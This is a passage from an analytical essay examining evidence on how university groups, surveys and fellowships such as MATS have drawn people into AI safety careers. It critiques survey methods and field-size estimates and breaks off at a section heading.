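Rose took the uneven distribution of credit as a sign that there might be, or might once have been, room for much more impact at universities such as Princeton and MIT. The rate per head strengthens the case for MIT. Its students were evidently open to longtermist work, but its groups had received little of the credit, so a group as well established as Oxford's might have brought many more of them into it.

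The same figures also suggest that MIT and Yale students did not need a group. They could have read Bostrom, found 80,000 Hours online or talked to a friend who worked in the field, and respondents credited all three kinds of influence. If so, a stronger group at MIT would have spent much of its time on people who were already heading into the field, though it might have helped some of them get there a year or so sooner.

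The disagreement is about how much a group adds where the rate is already high. Suppose Oxford's group doubled the university's rate from 0.7 to 1.4 per thousand students. If a strong group at MIT would also double the rate there, it would add 3.4 people per thousand, nearly five times as many as Oxford's did. If a group adds about the same number of people anywhere, MIT would gain 0.7 per thousand, and there would be no special reason to start there. If nearly all the MIT students who could be interested had already found the field, a group would add almost nobody. A survey of success stories can't show which of these is right.

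This does count against the idea that groups were the main reason some universities supplied more people than others. If they had been, Harvard should have been ahead of Yale, because its groups were older and received far more credit. Subject choice might explain MIT's high rate, since 68 per cent of respondents had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, whereas only about 45 per cent of Harvard's undergraduates were taking those subjects in 2015. But it doesn't explain Yale's rate, because Yale is no more of a technical university than Harvard. So around 2015 to 2018, other routes into the field seem to have mattered at least as much as the strength of the campus group.

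Harvard and MIT are neighbours, and Rose assigned points to the group a person attended, not the university where they studied. An MIT student who went to meetings at Harvard would therefore have added to Harvard's score. If this happened often, groups contributed more to MIT's high rate than the credit for MIT's own groups suggests.

### Separating the group from the student body

A university can send many people into longtermist work for two reasons. Its group may change what students do (a group effect), or its students may be unusually likely to choose such work even without one (a student-body effect). A single survey of people who entered the field does not separate these effects.

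To separate a group's effect from that of the student body, researchers would need to count everyone from each university who entered the field, including people unknown to the funder. They would also need the number of graduates each year, the date each group became active, and a list of its members that included those who went on to do something else. They could then compare universities before and after a group started. Suppose entry rises from 2 to 5 graduates per thousand at a university that gains a group, and from 2 to 4 at a similar university that does not. The student body accounts for the initial 2 per thousand at both universities, growing interest in the field accounts for the next 2, and the group accounts for the remaining 1. Someone who only counted alumni at the first university would have credited the group with up to 5 per thousand.

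CEA chose ten universities for intensive support in 2024, including MIT and Yale but not Princeton, which allows a rough test of this. If entry from MIT and Yale rose much faster than entry from Princeton in the following years, that would support the view that the two universities had unused room. The test would be imperfect because CEA did not choose the universities at random and separate AI safety groups were growing on many campuses at the same time.

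*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, which published some of the 2023 results from Open Philanthropy's later survey, combines all university groups into a single item. It is therefore unknown whether Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard kept their lead once other groups had time to grow, or whether the AI safety clubs founded after 2020 follow the same pattern.

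## The 2023 survey and published career histories

When Open Philanthropy repeated its survey in 2023, 82 of the 329 respondents listed a university group among the four things that had mattered most to their careers, more than listed any other influence. Respondents again answered without prompting, and their answers ranged from organised programmes to "my partner" and "inherent curiosity". Asya Bergal, who makes capacity-building grants at Coefficient Giving, published the figures in 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

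| Influence | People who named it | Share of respondents | Minimum share of all listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 82 | 25% | 6% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% | 5% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% | 3% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% | 3% |
| "Broad group" | 22 | 7% | 2% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% | 1% |
| Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong | 15 | 5% | 1% |

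Bergal reports the counts and the shares of respondents. The last column is each count divided by 1,316, the total number of listings if all 329 respondents gave four answers. If some gave fewer, the true shares of listings are a little higher.

The respondents worked on global catastrophic risks or were fairly likely to do so. They included employees of AI companies, staff of technical, policy and capacity-building organisations, and promising people early in their careers. Bergal does not say how many were in each group. The 25 per cent is therefore a share of this wider group, not of AI safety researchers alone, and some of the 82 had probably not yet made a career change in the strict sense.

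Staff sorted the answers by hand into categories that Bergal calls somewhat subjective. Bergal does not define "broad group". The label could cover city and national groups, or vague answers such as "EA community", which were common in 2020. If all 22 people meant an organised group and none of them also named a university group, 104 respondents (32 per cent) named a group of some kind.

The categories also affect the ranking. "University group" combines clubs on many campuses, while each writer has a separate row. Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and the blogger Scott Alexander together received 101 mentions. Some people probably named more than one of the six, but a single category for writing might still have matched or beaten university groups. The groups' lead over conferences is too large to be chance, but their lead over 80,000 Hours is only 16 people, which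 could be chance unless most respondents who named one also named the other.

### What the percentages count

A respondent can name a group among four influences without having entered the field through it. For example, she might list her club because she made her closest friends there, though a book had already persuaded her to work on AI safety.

The 25 per cent also can't be compared with the percentages from the 2020 survey's top factors measure, because it is a share of people, not of listings. In 2020, groups and discussion platforms received about 10 per cent of the listings that staff could assign to a known source. As a share of all listings, the 2020 figure was about 4 per cent, including online forums, and the 2023 figure for university groups alone was at least 6 per cent. That suggests an increase, but a smaller one than the apparent rise from 10 to 25 per cent.

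A modest change in how respondents were recruited could account for the whole increase. Bergal notes that the surveyors found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity building themselves. Suppose 60 of the 329 respondents came through organisations close to student groups, and half of those 60 named a group. Then only 52 of the other 269, or 19 per cent, would have had to name one to reach the total of 82. That is about the highest rate the 2020 answers allow. The 60 is hypothetical, since Bergal does not give the real number.

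Bergal also warns that the funder's name may have prompted respondents to think of things it had paid for. This matters most for another of the published results, that 60 per cent of respondents listed at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. One mention in four was enough to count. If each answer had an independent 20 per cent chance of naming something the team funded, the share of people with at least one such answer would be

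1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59.

So about a fifth of the listings could produce a figure of about 60 per cent. The minimum share is only 15 per cent, which is what 197 people with one such answer each would make up of 1,316 listings. The result also depends on how much of the field the team funded. Its grantees have included 80,000 Hours, CEA, MATS, BlueDot and many university groups, so anyone who had taken part in a well-known programme was likely to have taken part in one it funded. Bergal says the team tries to correct for some of these biases in its own work but does not publish corrected figures.

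80,000 Hours cites the same result to support its view that AI safety would have grown much less without active field-building. That view is about counterfactual impact, whereas the respondents were attributing credit. 80,000 Hours is also one of the funded organisations the respondents credited most often.

The survey came before most of the growth in AI safety clubs. Bergal thinks it mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and the Harvard AI Safety Team only started in 2022. In the summer of 2023, CEA still described more support for AI safety groups as a possible future project. Most of the 82 people were therefore probably thinking of effective altruism groups. Bergal believes many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that encountering AI safety directly is now more common. She advises against treating the percentages as current, although she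 expects many of the influences to remain strong.

Without a breakdown by university, the 82 may have come mostly from Oxford and Harvard, or from dozens of campuses.

### Nine career histories

Bergal could not share what individual respondents had written, so she asked nine people with jobs she considered high-impact how they had ended up in those jobs, and then which influences had been most important or most counterfactual.

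| Person and work in 2026 | Earlier route to the ideas | Part a student group played |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Kaufman, Redwood Research | Worried about superintelligence from an early age | Harvard AI Safety Team, his first contact with people in the field |
| Gabriel Wu, OpenAI | Received Ord's book *The Precipice* on arriving at Harvard | Went to weekly dinners before the Harvard team existed, later directed it |
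| Max Nadeau, Coefficient Giving | Expected human-level AI from high school | Harvard's AI safety community, his first contact with people in the field |
| Catherine Brewer, Coefficient Giving | Found 80,000 Hours online before university | Oxford effective altruism group, a later step |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Read an online novel by Yudkowsky at 14 | Cambridge effective altruism group, a later step |
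| Ryan Kidd, MATS | Read the same novel and LessWrong in high school | Helped run Queensland's effective altruism group, a later step |
| Rachel Weinberg, AI Futures Project | Heard of effective altruism from high-school friends | Started a group at her university, a later step |
| Aric Floyd, the video channel AI in Context | Found a charity evaluator online, then a CEA student summit | Never had time for Stanford's group, but its leaders recruited him |
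| Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo Research | Received Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university | None mentioned |

In at least eight of the nine cases, the person came across the ideas somewhere other than a student group, often before university. Wu may be the exception. Bergal does not say who gave Wu the book, but Harvard students were handing out books on existential risk around then, so it may have come from the people who later started the team.

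The groups more often provided contact with other people who took the ideas seriously. Nadeau had worried about AI for years without knowing that anyone worked on the problem, and he calls getting connected with the people at Harvard "really counterfactual". Kaufman joined the Harvard team's reading group and made most of his close friends there. He thinks he probably would not have seriously considered a career in AI safety without a community of able people planning one.

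Kaufman's career is also an example of how later steps can depend on a group. At a retreat held by the Harvard and MIT clubs, he talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the nonprofit Redwood Research. He then applied to MATS, spent his fellowship at Redwood and stayed on. He thinks the conversation was probably decisive in getting him the job and that interning at Redwood was necessary for him to take it. The group, the conversation and the internship could all have been necessary. Kaufman imagines that without the club he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". That is some evidence that the club made a difference, but he might still have found his way to MATS without it after a period of confusion.

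Wu credits the Harvard team with noticing him and pushing him to apply for things. He thinks this made him much more likely to attend REMIX, a bootcamp on the inner workings of AI models, which led towards an internship at Redwood. A student with the same interests but no organiser encouraging them to apply might have missed both.

Brewer gives the only numerical estimate of a group's effect. Friends from the Oxford group argued with Brewer about AI safety, and someone there recommended a summer research fellowship. Brewer guesses that knowing people in Oxford who already thought about AI safety led Brewer to take it seriously about six months earlier. The effect may have been more than a speed-up, since Brewer adds that this led to the fellowship and that an application six months later might have failed or never happened.

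Nanda is the clearest example of someone who was headed for a different career. He had expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a full-time offer from the trading firm Jane Street. The Cambridge group gave him friends and a sense that he might work on AI safety. A call with 80,000 Hours then persuaded him to explore the field before he was certain about it, and he spent a year on three research internships before joining Anthropic. His move to AI safety may well have been a real change of direction, but the group was one of several things that contributed to it.

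Kidd puts his university group first among seven influences, ahead of *The Precipice* and a workshop in Berkeley. He says it introduced him to AI safety, although he had read LessWrong at school, and gave him experience managing projects. Much of that experience came from helping to run the group, so his account is better evidence for the effects of organising a group than of attending one. He was doing a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland, which is not on the funder's 2020 list of 15 universities.

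Weinberg founded a group but does not mention it among her most important influences. Floyd was never an active member of Stanford's group, but he credits a request from people at Stanford to help with community-building, which included work at MIT. A count of members would include Weinberg and probably leave out Floyd, the reverse of how they assign credit. Hobbhahn credits personal grants, people who already took AI safety seriously, and MATS. He thinks Apollo Research, which he founded to test AI models for deception, would not exist without MATS. He does not say whether the person who handed him *Superintelligence* belonged to a student group.

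Bergal acknowledges that she partly cherry-picked these people to illustrate the funder's evidence, looking for those who had started in the past five years and already had visible achievements. At least five of the nine have worked for Coefficient Giving or for projects it funds. Nadeau and Brewer are Bergal's colleagues, Kidd runs MATS, Floyd came to video work through 80,000 Hours, and Weinberg founded The Curve, a conference the funder has supported. The nine are not a random sample of former students, though they may be right about what helped them.

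Nanda wrote his own account. For the other eight, the AI model Claude summarised each person's story, and Bergal added their lightly edited remarks on what had mattered most. The summaries are short and could omit a club that someone mentioned in passing, so the absence of a group from Hobbhahn's history is weaker evidence than Kaufman's direct statement that a group mattered.

### Do career paths respond to deliberate effort?

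Bergal concludes from the survey and the career histories that some interventions are easy to carry out and reliably change careers. She argues that the same kinds of programme would not keep appearing in people's accounts if career choices were too random and chaotic for anyone to influence deliberately.

This conclusion supports what she calls the multiplier effect. A researcher with 40 years of work ahead could spend one of them recruiting an equally able friend. If the friend would otherwise never join the field, the two contribute 39 + 40 = 79 years, almost twice the 40 the researcher would have contributed alone. But if the friend would have joined one year later anyway, the total is 79 years whether or not the researcher recruits. The multiplier therefore depends on counterfactual impact, which the published results do not measure.

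The survey is evidence that the groups' effects on careers aren't completely random. A quarter of respondents named a university group without seeing a list, which would be hard to explain if groups were irrelevant to what they did next. Success stories alone can't support the stronger claim that groups "reliably" affect careers. Nadeau calls his invitation to an important workshop "extremely random". He expected to stay near San Francisco for three days but stayed for six weeks, after someone he met there offered him a teaching job. An organiser can't plan a particular meeting like that, but holding enough workshops might produce such meetings at a steady rate.

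Bergal suggests two reasons why groups and events might work even when they are not exceptionally good. Newcomers can talk to professionals, ideally one to one. Being among others at the same stage may also turn an abstract interest into a serious plan, though Bergal presents this as speculation from anecdotes. Several of the histories fit this account, which would also explain why books often came first in people's stories but did not determine their careers.

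On this evidence, Bergal argues in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many of the people AI safety organisations are now hiring for technical and policy work could found or help start capacity-building organisations, and would do more good that way. She has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work. Shlegeris, whom she interviewed for the essay, thinks past capacity building has gone quite well but does not know how many of these recruits could do it. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the essay's reliance on anecdotal evidence and thought that ten years earlier the movement would have considered it almost heretical compared with randomised trials.

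### The objections on LessWrong

Readers on LessWrong mostly argued about whether bringing more people into AI safety does good. One expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and thought that perhaps half of the people who started in the next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. That reader would already give lower priority to early recruitment, where student groups do most of their work. Another replied that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand and respond to the situation, rather than from research.

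Bergal, who posts as abergal, agreed in response to a similar question that short timelines weaken the case for working with high-school students. But she had often seen people, including some university students, go from first involvement to useful work in less than a year. The published histories include slower cases, such as Hobbhahn, who received *Superintelligence* in 2015 and began AI safety research in 2022. Short timelines could still remove much of a group's value if its quickest members need a year and most of the others need three or four.

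Another commenter asked what people give up when they move into AI safety, using the example of someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless. The commenter had met dozens of people who felt pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills. Another reader replied that two doctors with public health backgrounds now do excellent work on AI risk. Their example shows that such moves can succeed, but not that they usually do more good than staying in the original field. Students have less experience to give up, though the most able may have good alternatives.

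Several commenters worried that recruits end up making AI more powerful. One, who works with MATS, said that eight of its alumni have safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job. Nobody offered a similar figure for student groups. The net effect also depends on how much harm each capabilities researcher does compared with the good each safety researcher does, and commenters disagreed about that.

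In the broadest version of this worry, a commenter argued that capacity building has probably done more harm than good, because DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of earlier efforts to draw people into work on existential risk. Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, replied that anyone who counts the harms so broadly must count the benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of taking the problem seriously.

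abergal largely agreed with Habryka. Her intuition was that without the movement the world would have gained little extra time and would have faced the risks more blindly. She also expected any future acceleration to be much smaller, because AI now attracts huge resources from people with no interest in catastrophic risk. These are judgments about history that a survey of careers can't test. They matter for groups all the same, since Wu and Nanda both do safety work at companies that build frontier AI, and a critic of those companies could accept that a student group had changed their careers and still doubt that the change was for the better.

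## Wider surveys, fellowship records and a head count of researchers

Open Philanthropy found the respondents to both of its surveys largely through people and organisations it already knew. Rethink Priorities lets anyone take the EA Survey. Its invitation, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, welcomed people "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely". Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports roughly 1,850 respondents. Few are likely to be AI safety researchers, and many mainly give to charity, but Open Philanthropy didn't choose them.

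### How people found effective altruism

About 8 per cent of the 2024 respondents had first heard of effective altruism through a local or university group. Respondents could choose only one source, and personal contacts (17.9 per cent), 80,000 Hours (15.8 per cent) and books, articles or blog posts (12.7 per cent) were each more common. Rethink Priorities also asked what had been important for getting involved and let respondents choose any number of answers. Groups came fourth, chosen by 30.6 per cent, behind 80,000 Hours (59.2 per cent), personal contact (45 per cent) and the charity evaluator GiveWell (34.2 per cent).

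| What respondents credited to a group | All | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hearing of effective altruism | about 8% | 10.1% | 6.4% |
| Getting involved | 30.6% | 40.5% | 19.0% |
| Being able to do more good, past 12 months | 18.2% | 23.8% | 10.9% |
| A valuable new personal connection, past year | 28.2% | 38.7% | 14.3% |

City and university groups are one category in all four rows, so the figures are upper limits for university groups. The published results don't break the category down by university.

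Highly engaged people credited groups about twice as often as others on most of these questions. Part of that gap is circular. Respondents rated their own engagement, and the top two levels of the scale listed organising a meetup and helping to lead a group as examples. Someone who runs a group is therefore highly engaged by definition, and will probably also say that a group helped.

The jump from 8 to 30.6 per cent arises mostly because people could tick several items, so it is not good evidence that groups are much better at involving people than at reaching them. Those who ticked anything ticked 3.73 items on average, so groups received about 30.6 ÷ 3.73 = 8.2 per cent of the ticks, almost exactly their share of first contacts. 80,000 Hours likewise got about 16 per cent on both counts. But the two figures do show that most people who credit a group first heard of the movement elsewhere.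 About 31 in every 100 respondents credit a group and only 8 first heard of the movement through one, which leaves at least 23 of the 31, or roughly three-quarters. The nine career histories that the funder published follow the same pattern.

Groups have become more important since the survey began. In 2014 about 10 per cent of respondents called them important for getting involved, and in 2015 they accounted for 3 per cent of first contacts. *EA Survey 2022* also listed groups among the sources that had become more common, but the growth seems to have stopped. Jessica McCurdy, CEA's head of groups, cited 36.8 per cent from the 2022 survey on a slide about the groups' record (McCurdy, in *Rekindling the Fire*), and the 2024 figure for getting involved is about 6 points lower. Some of the drop may be due to who answered the survey. In 2024, 14.6 per cent of respondents came through the blog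 Astral Codex Ten, and without them the figure for groups rises to 33.4 per cent.

The way respondents were recruited affected the results much more in a survey that 80,000 Hours ran among its own users in 2022. The organisation advertised the survey in its newsletter and podcast and wrote personally to people it had helped. Of the respondents, 61 per cent named 80,000 Hours as the biggest influence on their careers, and only 5 per cent had learned of effective altruism through a local or university group.

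Groups and 80,000 Hours are among the main influences in both the EA Survey and the funder's surveys, but their order differs. In the funder's 2023 survey, slightly more people named a university group than 80,000 Hours, whereas in the EA Survey almost twice as many ticked 80,000 Hours as ticked groups of any kind. The EA Survey's less committed respondents explain only a little of this difference. Among its highly engaged respondents, groups overtake GiveWell and come third, but 80,000 Hours still leads groups by more than 20 points. Removing everyone who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours lowers its figure only from 59.2 to 53.2 per cent.

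The way the question was asked is a better explanation. EA Survey respondents chose from a list, while the 2023 respondents answered in their own words. Using a list also lowered the groups' ranking in the funder's 2020 survey. So the two sources may conflict less than their rankings suggest. A member of the EA Survey team, commenting on *Supporting online connections*, called the surveys complementary and said it was not straightforward to decide when to use each one.

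Neither question in the EA Survey is about AI safety. A student who joined a group because of malaria nets would give the same answers whether they stayed with that cause or moved to AI safety five years later. Such moves are common, since about 60 per cent of the longtermists in earlier EA Surveys had previously put another cause first. The survey can therefore show that groups bring people into the movement that supplied much of the AI safety field, but not how many of them later joined that field.

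Group membership is also unusually low in the United States and Britain, which have the best-known groups. In 2024, 21.9 per cent of American and 25.8 per cent of British respondents belonged to a local group, compared with 40 to 80 per cent in many other countries. These figures cover current membership, so graduates who have left a university group and not joined another don't count as members. Even so, most people in the movement in both countries evidently stay in it without a group, which makes it harder to argue that they could only have entered through one.

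### Fellowship records

Joining a fellowship such as MATS is much closer to getting a job in AI safety than answering the EA Survey is, and fellowships keep records on every applicant. They could easily record who had belonged to a student group, but the published data contain almost nothing about membership.

The widest dataset covers 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including MATS, the AI governance programme GovAI and the Talos Network. One researcher compiled it by hand from the fellows' profiles, and chose programmes advanced enough to lead straight to a job. Of the 647, 139 (21.5 per cent) had done at least one other fellowship. Only 80 (12.4 per cent) had done one beforehand, and 72 (11.1 per cent) did one afterwards.

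The researcher concluded that these programmes mostly recruit people from outside the usual sequence of AI safety fellowships. The dataset doesn't record membership of university groups, so it can't show how many of the other 88 per cent had belonged to one. Profiles may also leave out short or part-time programmes, which would make the 12.4 per cent figure too low.

These numbers suggest that the path of Ruth, the hypothetical student who went from a club to SPAR and then to MATS, is unusual. Only 13 people had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, about 6 per cent of the 218 MATS fellows in the dataset. Adding up alumni lists would also count some people more than once. If every fellowship these people attended lists them as alumni, including fellowships outside the nine, such as SPAR, more than a fifth of them will appear on at least two lists, not counting student groups' lists.

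MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses, less than a quarter of the 500 or more researchers it has supported. MATS (2026) advises treating the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. The employment figures need even more caution. According to MATS's written summary, 50 to 80 per cent or more of respondents were at AI safety organisations. Its table, which covers 106 respondents, implies that about 95 per cent were at AI safety organisations and 81 per cent were at frontier AI companies. These two percentages are very unlikely to both describe current jobs.

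When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS's summary puts connections and credentials ahead of skills, although skills had the highest count. These answers cover only help from MATS itself, so they would not show whether a student group had pushed an alumnus to apply.

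An earlier survey shows roughly how much non-response could matter. The *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024), by the pseudonymous utilistrutil and colleagues at MATS, surveyed alumni of the first four programmes and got 72 responses, a rate of 46 per cent. Of the respondents, 78 per cent, or about 56 people, were working or interning in alignment or doing alignment research independently. There were about 157 alumni in all, so the true rate would be 36 per cent if none of the non-respondents had stayed in the field and 90 per cent if all of them had. One respondent said they had since got more people at their university interested in alignment, so influence can also run from a fellowship back to a campus.

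The applications are more informative than the alumni surveys because they include applicants who were rejected. About 2,200 people applied for MATS's summer 2026 programme, and mentors' teams ranked 189 of them as candidates. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* compares applicants' degrees and whether they were still enrolled, but not where they had studied. The form asked about previous involvement in AI safety, including courses and research programmes, but a fault swapped the boxes for naming specific courses and programmes, so most of that detail is unreliable.

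MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number of kinds of involvement an applicant ticked was almost useless for predicting whether any team ranked them. In random pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant had ticked more kinds about 52.5 per cent of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. A score for how closely applicants' ordering of AI risks matched MATS's own did better, at 64.6 per cent. Among the fifth of applicants with the highest scores, 15.1 per cent were ranked, against 3.8 per cent in the lowest fifth.

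This is some evidence against using exposure to measure what groups achieve, since a long list of programmes did little to improve an applicant's chances. It is weaker evidence against the groups themselves, because a reading course might well teach students to think about AI risks the way MATS does, and one good course would raise the score more than three superficial ones.

Contacts were a better predictor. In MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 250 of 2,203 applicants had a referee at an AI safety organisation. Teams ranked 19.6 per cent of them and 7.2 per cent of the other applicants. Student groups often introduce members to professionals, as the Harvard and MIT retreat did for Adam Kaufman, and these introductions may be one way the groups help. But applicants with such referees had usually already worked with someone in the field, and MATS found that other parts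 of the application explained some of their advantage. About three-quarters of the ranked applicants (140 of 189) had no such referee.

MATS also expects applicants to know a good deal before they arrive. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes its ideal candidate as knowing as much about AI safety as someone who had finished the AI Safety Fundamentals alignment course, the later version of the syllabus that student groups use. Nearly half of that winter's 63 fellows were students. Asked what they would have done without the programme, 24 per cent of fellows said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent said a job at a technology company outside alignment. So something had already drawn at least 24 per cent of the fellows into the field before MATS took them on. It may have been a student group, a book or an online course, and one more question on the application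 form would help show which.

No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI safety researchers how they got into the field. *How to become an AI safety researcher* draws on interviews with eleven people in different organisations and kinds of work. Like the funder's nine career histories, it can show what paths exist but not how common each one is.

### How large the field is

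Without such a survey, the obvious way to estimate how many researchers came through university groups is to multiply the size of the field by the share of people who credit a group. The most recent detailed estimate of the field's size, from *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in total. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The same analyst had estimated 400 in 2022.

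The analyst listed organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley pointed out that the result is closer to a count of people at AI safety organisations than of people doing AI safety work. The list gave that centre 10 people, but it had about 18. Another commenter, from a Cambridge research centre listed with 25 people, thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. It counts five full-time equivalents for Harvard's AI safety student team, so the total includes one of the groups whose effect the calculation would measure.

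The list's largest errors are probably in its figures for AI companies. It gives OpenAI 25 people across both kinds of work, while another count found about 200 full-time safety staff there and 373 at four large AI companies together. Including people at companies and in academia gives a much larger total. *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours that several thousand people work on major risks from AI. The estimates differ mostly because they define the field differently, and 1,100 is the better figure only for organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety.

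### Why a quarter of the field is not a head count

In the 2023 survey, 25 per cent of respondents named a university group among their four main influences. Multiplying gives

1,100 × 0.25 = 275.

Reporting this as "about 275 AI safety researchers entered the field through university groups" would be wrong on almost every point.

The 275 are full-time equivalents rather than individual people. Not all are researchers, because the 1,100 includes advocates, civil servants and people who run training programmes.

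The 25 per cent also comes from a different population. The survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* covered all global catastrophic risks and included some people who had not yet started work on them, while the 1,100 includes about 135 government posts at the European AI Office and the British and American AI institutes. Some of those officials may have belonged to a student group, but nothing in the survey suggests that a quarter of them would name one.

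A bigger problem is that the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the field had about 400 full-time equivalents by the same analyst's estimate. Roughly 700 of the 1,100 have been added since, although some may be at organisations that the earlier count missed. The share of newcomers who credit a group could be higher than 25 per cent, because AI safety clubs spread to many more campuses after 2022, or much lower, because more people now come across AI safety at work or in the news. The table shows how much the estimate changes under different assumptions, which no source can settle.

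| Size of the field | Assumed share who would name a university group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 25% throughout | 275 |
| 1,100 | 25% of the first 400, 10% of the 700 added since | 170 |
| 1,100 | 25% of the first 400, 40% of the 700 added since | 380 |
| 3,000 | 25% throughout | 750 |
| 3,000 | 25% of 1,100, 5% of the other 1,900 | 370 |

The 3,000 is one reading of "several thousand", and the shares of 5, 10 and 40 per cent are invented. A wider definition of the field can nearly triple the answer, but only if academics and company staff outside the funder's network credit student groups as often as the people inside it. That seems unlikely, because someone who moved to a safety team from elsewhere in the same company had less need of a student group.

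Even with the right population and date, the product would measure only the impact people attribute to groups. Some people name a group without having entered the field through it, others enter through one and don't name it, and the survey doesn't show which is more common. In the EA Survey, most people who credit a group first heard of the ideas elsewhere, but this doesn't settle the question, because a person can know about AI safety for years before a group persuades them to work on it.

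None of the five results in the table estimates how many people would be missing from the field if the groups had never existed. Someone whose career was sped up by six months, like Catherine Brewer, would count as much as someone who changed career completely. The number of people whose careers changed because of a group could be a small fraction of 275, though it could be higher if some people forgot their group's influence.

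Narrowing the count to selective universities would add another unsupported step. The 2020 survey's figures for those universities are shares of credit, not of people. Multiplying 275 by one of these shares would mean assuming that the universities' share of recruits matched their share of credit, and that the pattern of 2015 to 2018 had lasted.

The sources therefore don't support even a rough range for the number of researchers who entered through university groups. The table is mainly useful for checking larger claims. If the groups accounted for half of a field of 1,100, for example, about 64 per cent of newcomers since 2022 would have to name them, which is well over twice the rate in a survey that probably already favoured the groups. In 2023, 82 people named a university group, so the number who give groups a large part of the credit is not trivial. But the funder has not published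 how many of those 82 were working in AI safety.

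## What groups and their supporters report about their alumni

No student group appears to have tracked a full cohort of members, including those who lost interest, even though groups know who took their courses. Most clubs at well-known universities publish attendance figures and the names of a few employers. Only Georgia Tech's club gives a figure for members who moved into AI safety roles.

| Club and period | People in its introductory course | Members | What it reports about careers |
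|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | About 130 enrolled, about 60 still attending | No figure | Several people more likely to pursue AI safety careers after a retreat |
| Harvard, 2025 | No figure | About 95 | Members work closely with named organisations |
| MIT, autumn 2026 | No figure | No figure | Members and alumni at six named organisations |
| Oxford, first half of 2022 | 65 signed up | No figure | At least two newcomers took part in a technical bootcamp |
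| Cambridge, 2025 | No figure | No figure | Alumni at three named organisations |
| Georgia Tech, 2024–25 | 96 to 128 | No figure | No count |
| Georgia Tech, 2025–26 | 169 accepted | 50 to 100 active | 15 or more in paid fellowships or full-time roles |

None of the clubs describes how it checked what its members went on to do. Organisers probably just kept in touch with people they knew, which tracks members who found jobs in the field more reliably than those who stopped replying.

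### Harvard and MIT

The Harvard AI Safety Team reported its first results three months after it began. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team* (2022) reported more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. But the organisers had made "considering career in alignment" the condition for joining, so the result mostly reflects the entry requirement.

The Harvard and MIT clubs expanded quickly that autumn, and the *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* gives several figures that could be read as the number of participants. More than 230 people applied for the introductory course, about 130 enrolled, and about 60 were still attending when the organisers wrote the update. Twenty students had research mentors. Two retreats had 85 attendees in total, including some people from the course and guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic.

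More people dropped out at MIT than at Harvard. The organisers suspected that the reasons were the lack of an office, a later start, fewer friends taking part together and a local dislike of reading groups. By contrast, two small reading groups on AI governance kept 14 of their 15 participants. Completion rates therefore reflect rooms and timetables as well as students' interest.

All the career results from that term were intentions. Several people at each retreat said they had become significantly more likely to work on alignment or a related field, but nobody could yet know whether they would. The research programme had begun only in late October, and its students had published nothing. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), where "CB" stands for community building, one of the people who set up the MIT group reported that AI safety programmes there had drawn about five times as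 many applications as effective altruism programmes with similar publicity. They had also attracted around two dozen students with top results in international competitions or significant research experience. The organiser found this exciting but thought the clubs were too young for anyone to be confident that it would lead to long-term impact.

Most undergraduates from that first intake have since had time to graduate and look for work, but neither club appears to have published what they went on to do. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* (2026) lists six organisations where members and alumni have gone on to work: OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research, the AI Futures Project, METR (which tests what AI systems can do) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It does not give the number of people who went to work at them.

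The club's alumni did not necessarily all study at MIT. The club accepts independent researchers and students from other Boston-area universities, and it expects applicants to have finished the introductory course or have equivalent experience, such as earlier safety research. Someone who had already done that research elsewhere could join for the office and the company of other members, then take a job at METR and appear among the club's alumni.

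Harvard's club, now the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), has about 95 members in the undergraduate college and several graduate schools, including law and business. AISST advertises that members have worked closely with OpenAI, Anthropic, the research group GovAI and others, which could mean either a summer project or a job.

The club reported that its members had released more than 24 technical papers and works on AI governance in a single summer (AISST, 2024). Undergraduates led or contributed substantially to many of them. But the members it features also include doctoral students, a postdoctoral researcher who had written three papers on MRI scans, and Samuel Marks, by then a safety researcher at Anthropic. Marks had organised the introductory course in 2022, so he was a teacher at the club rather than a recruit. The club acknowledges that "many come to AISST equipped to contribute".

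### Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Berkeley

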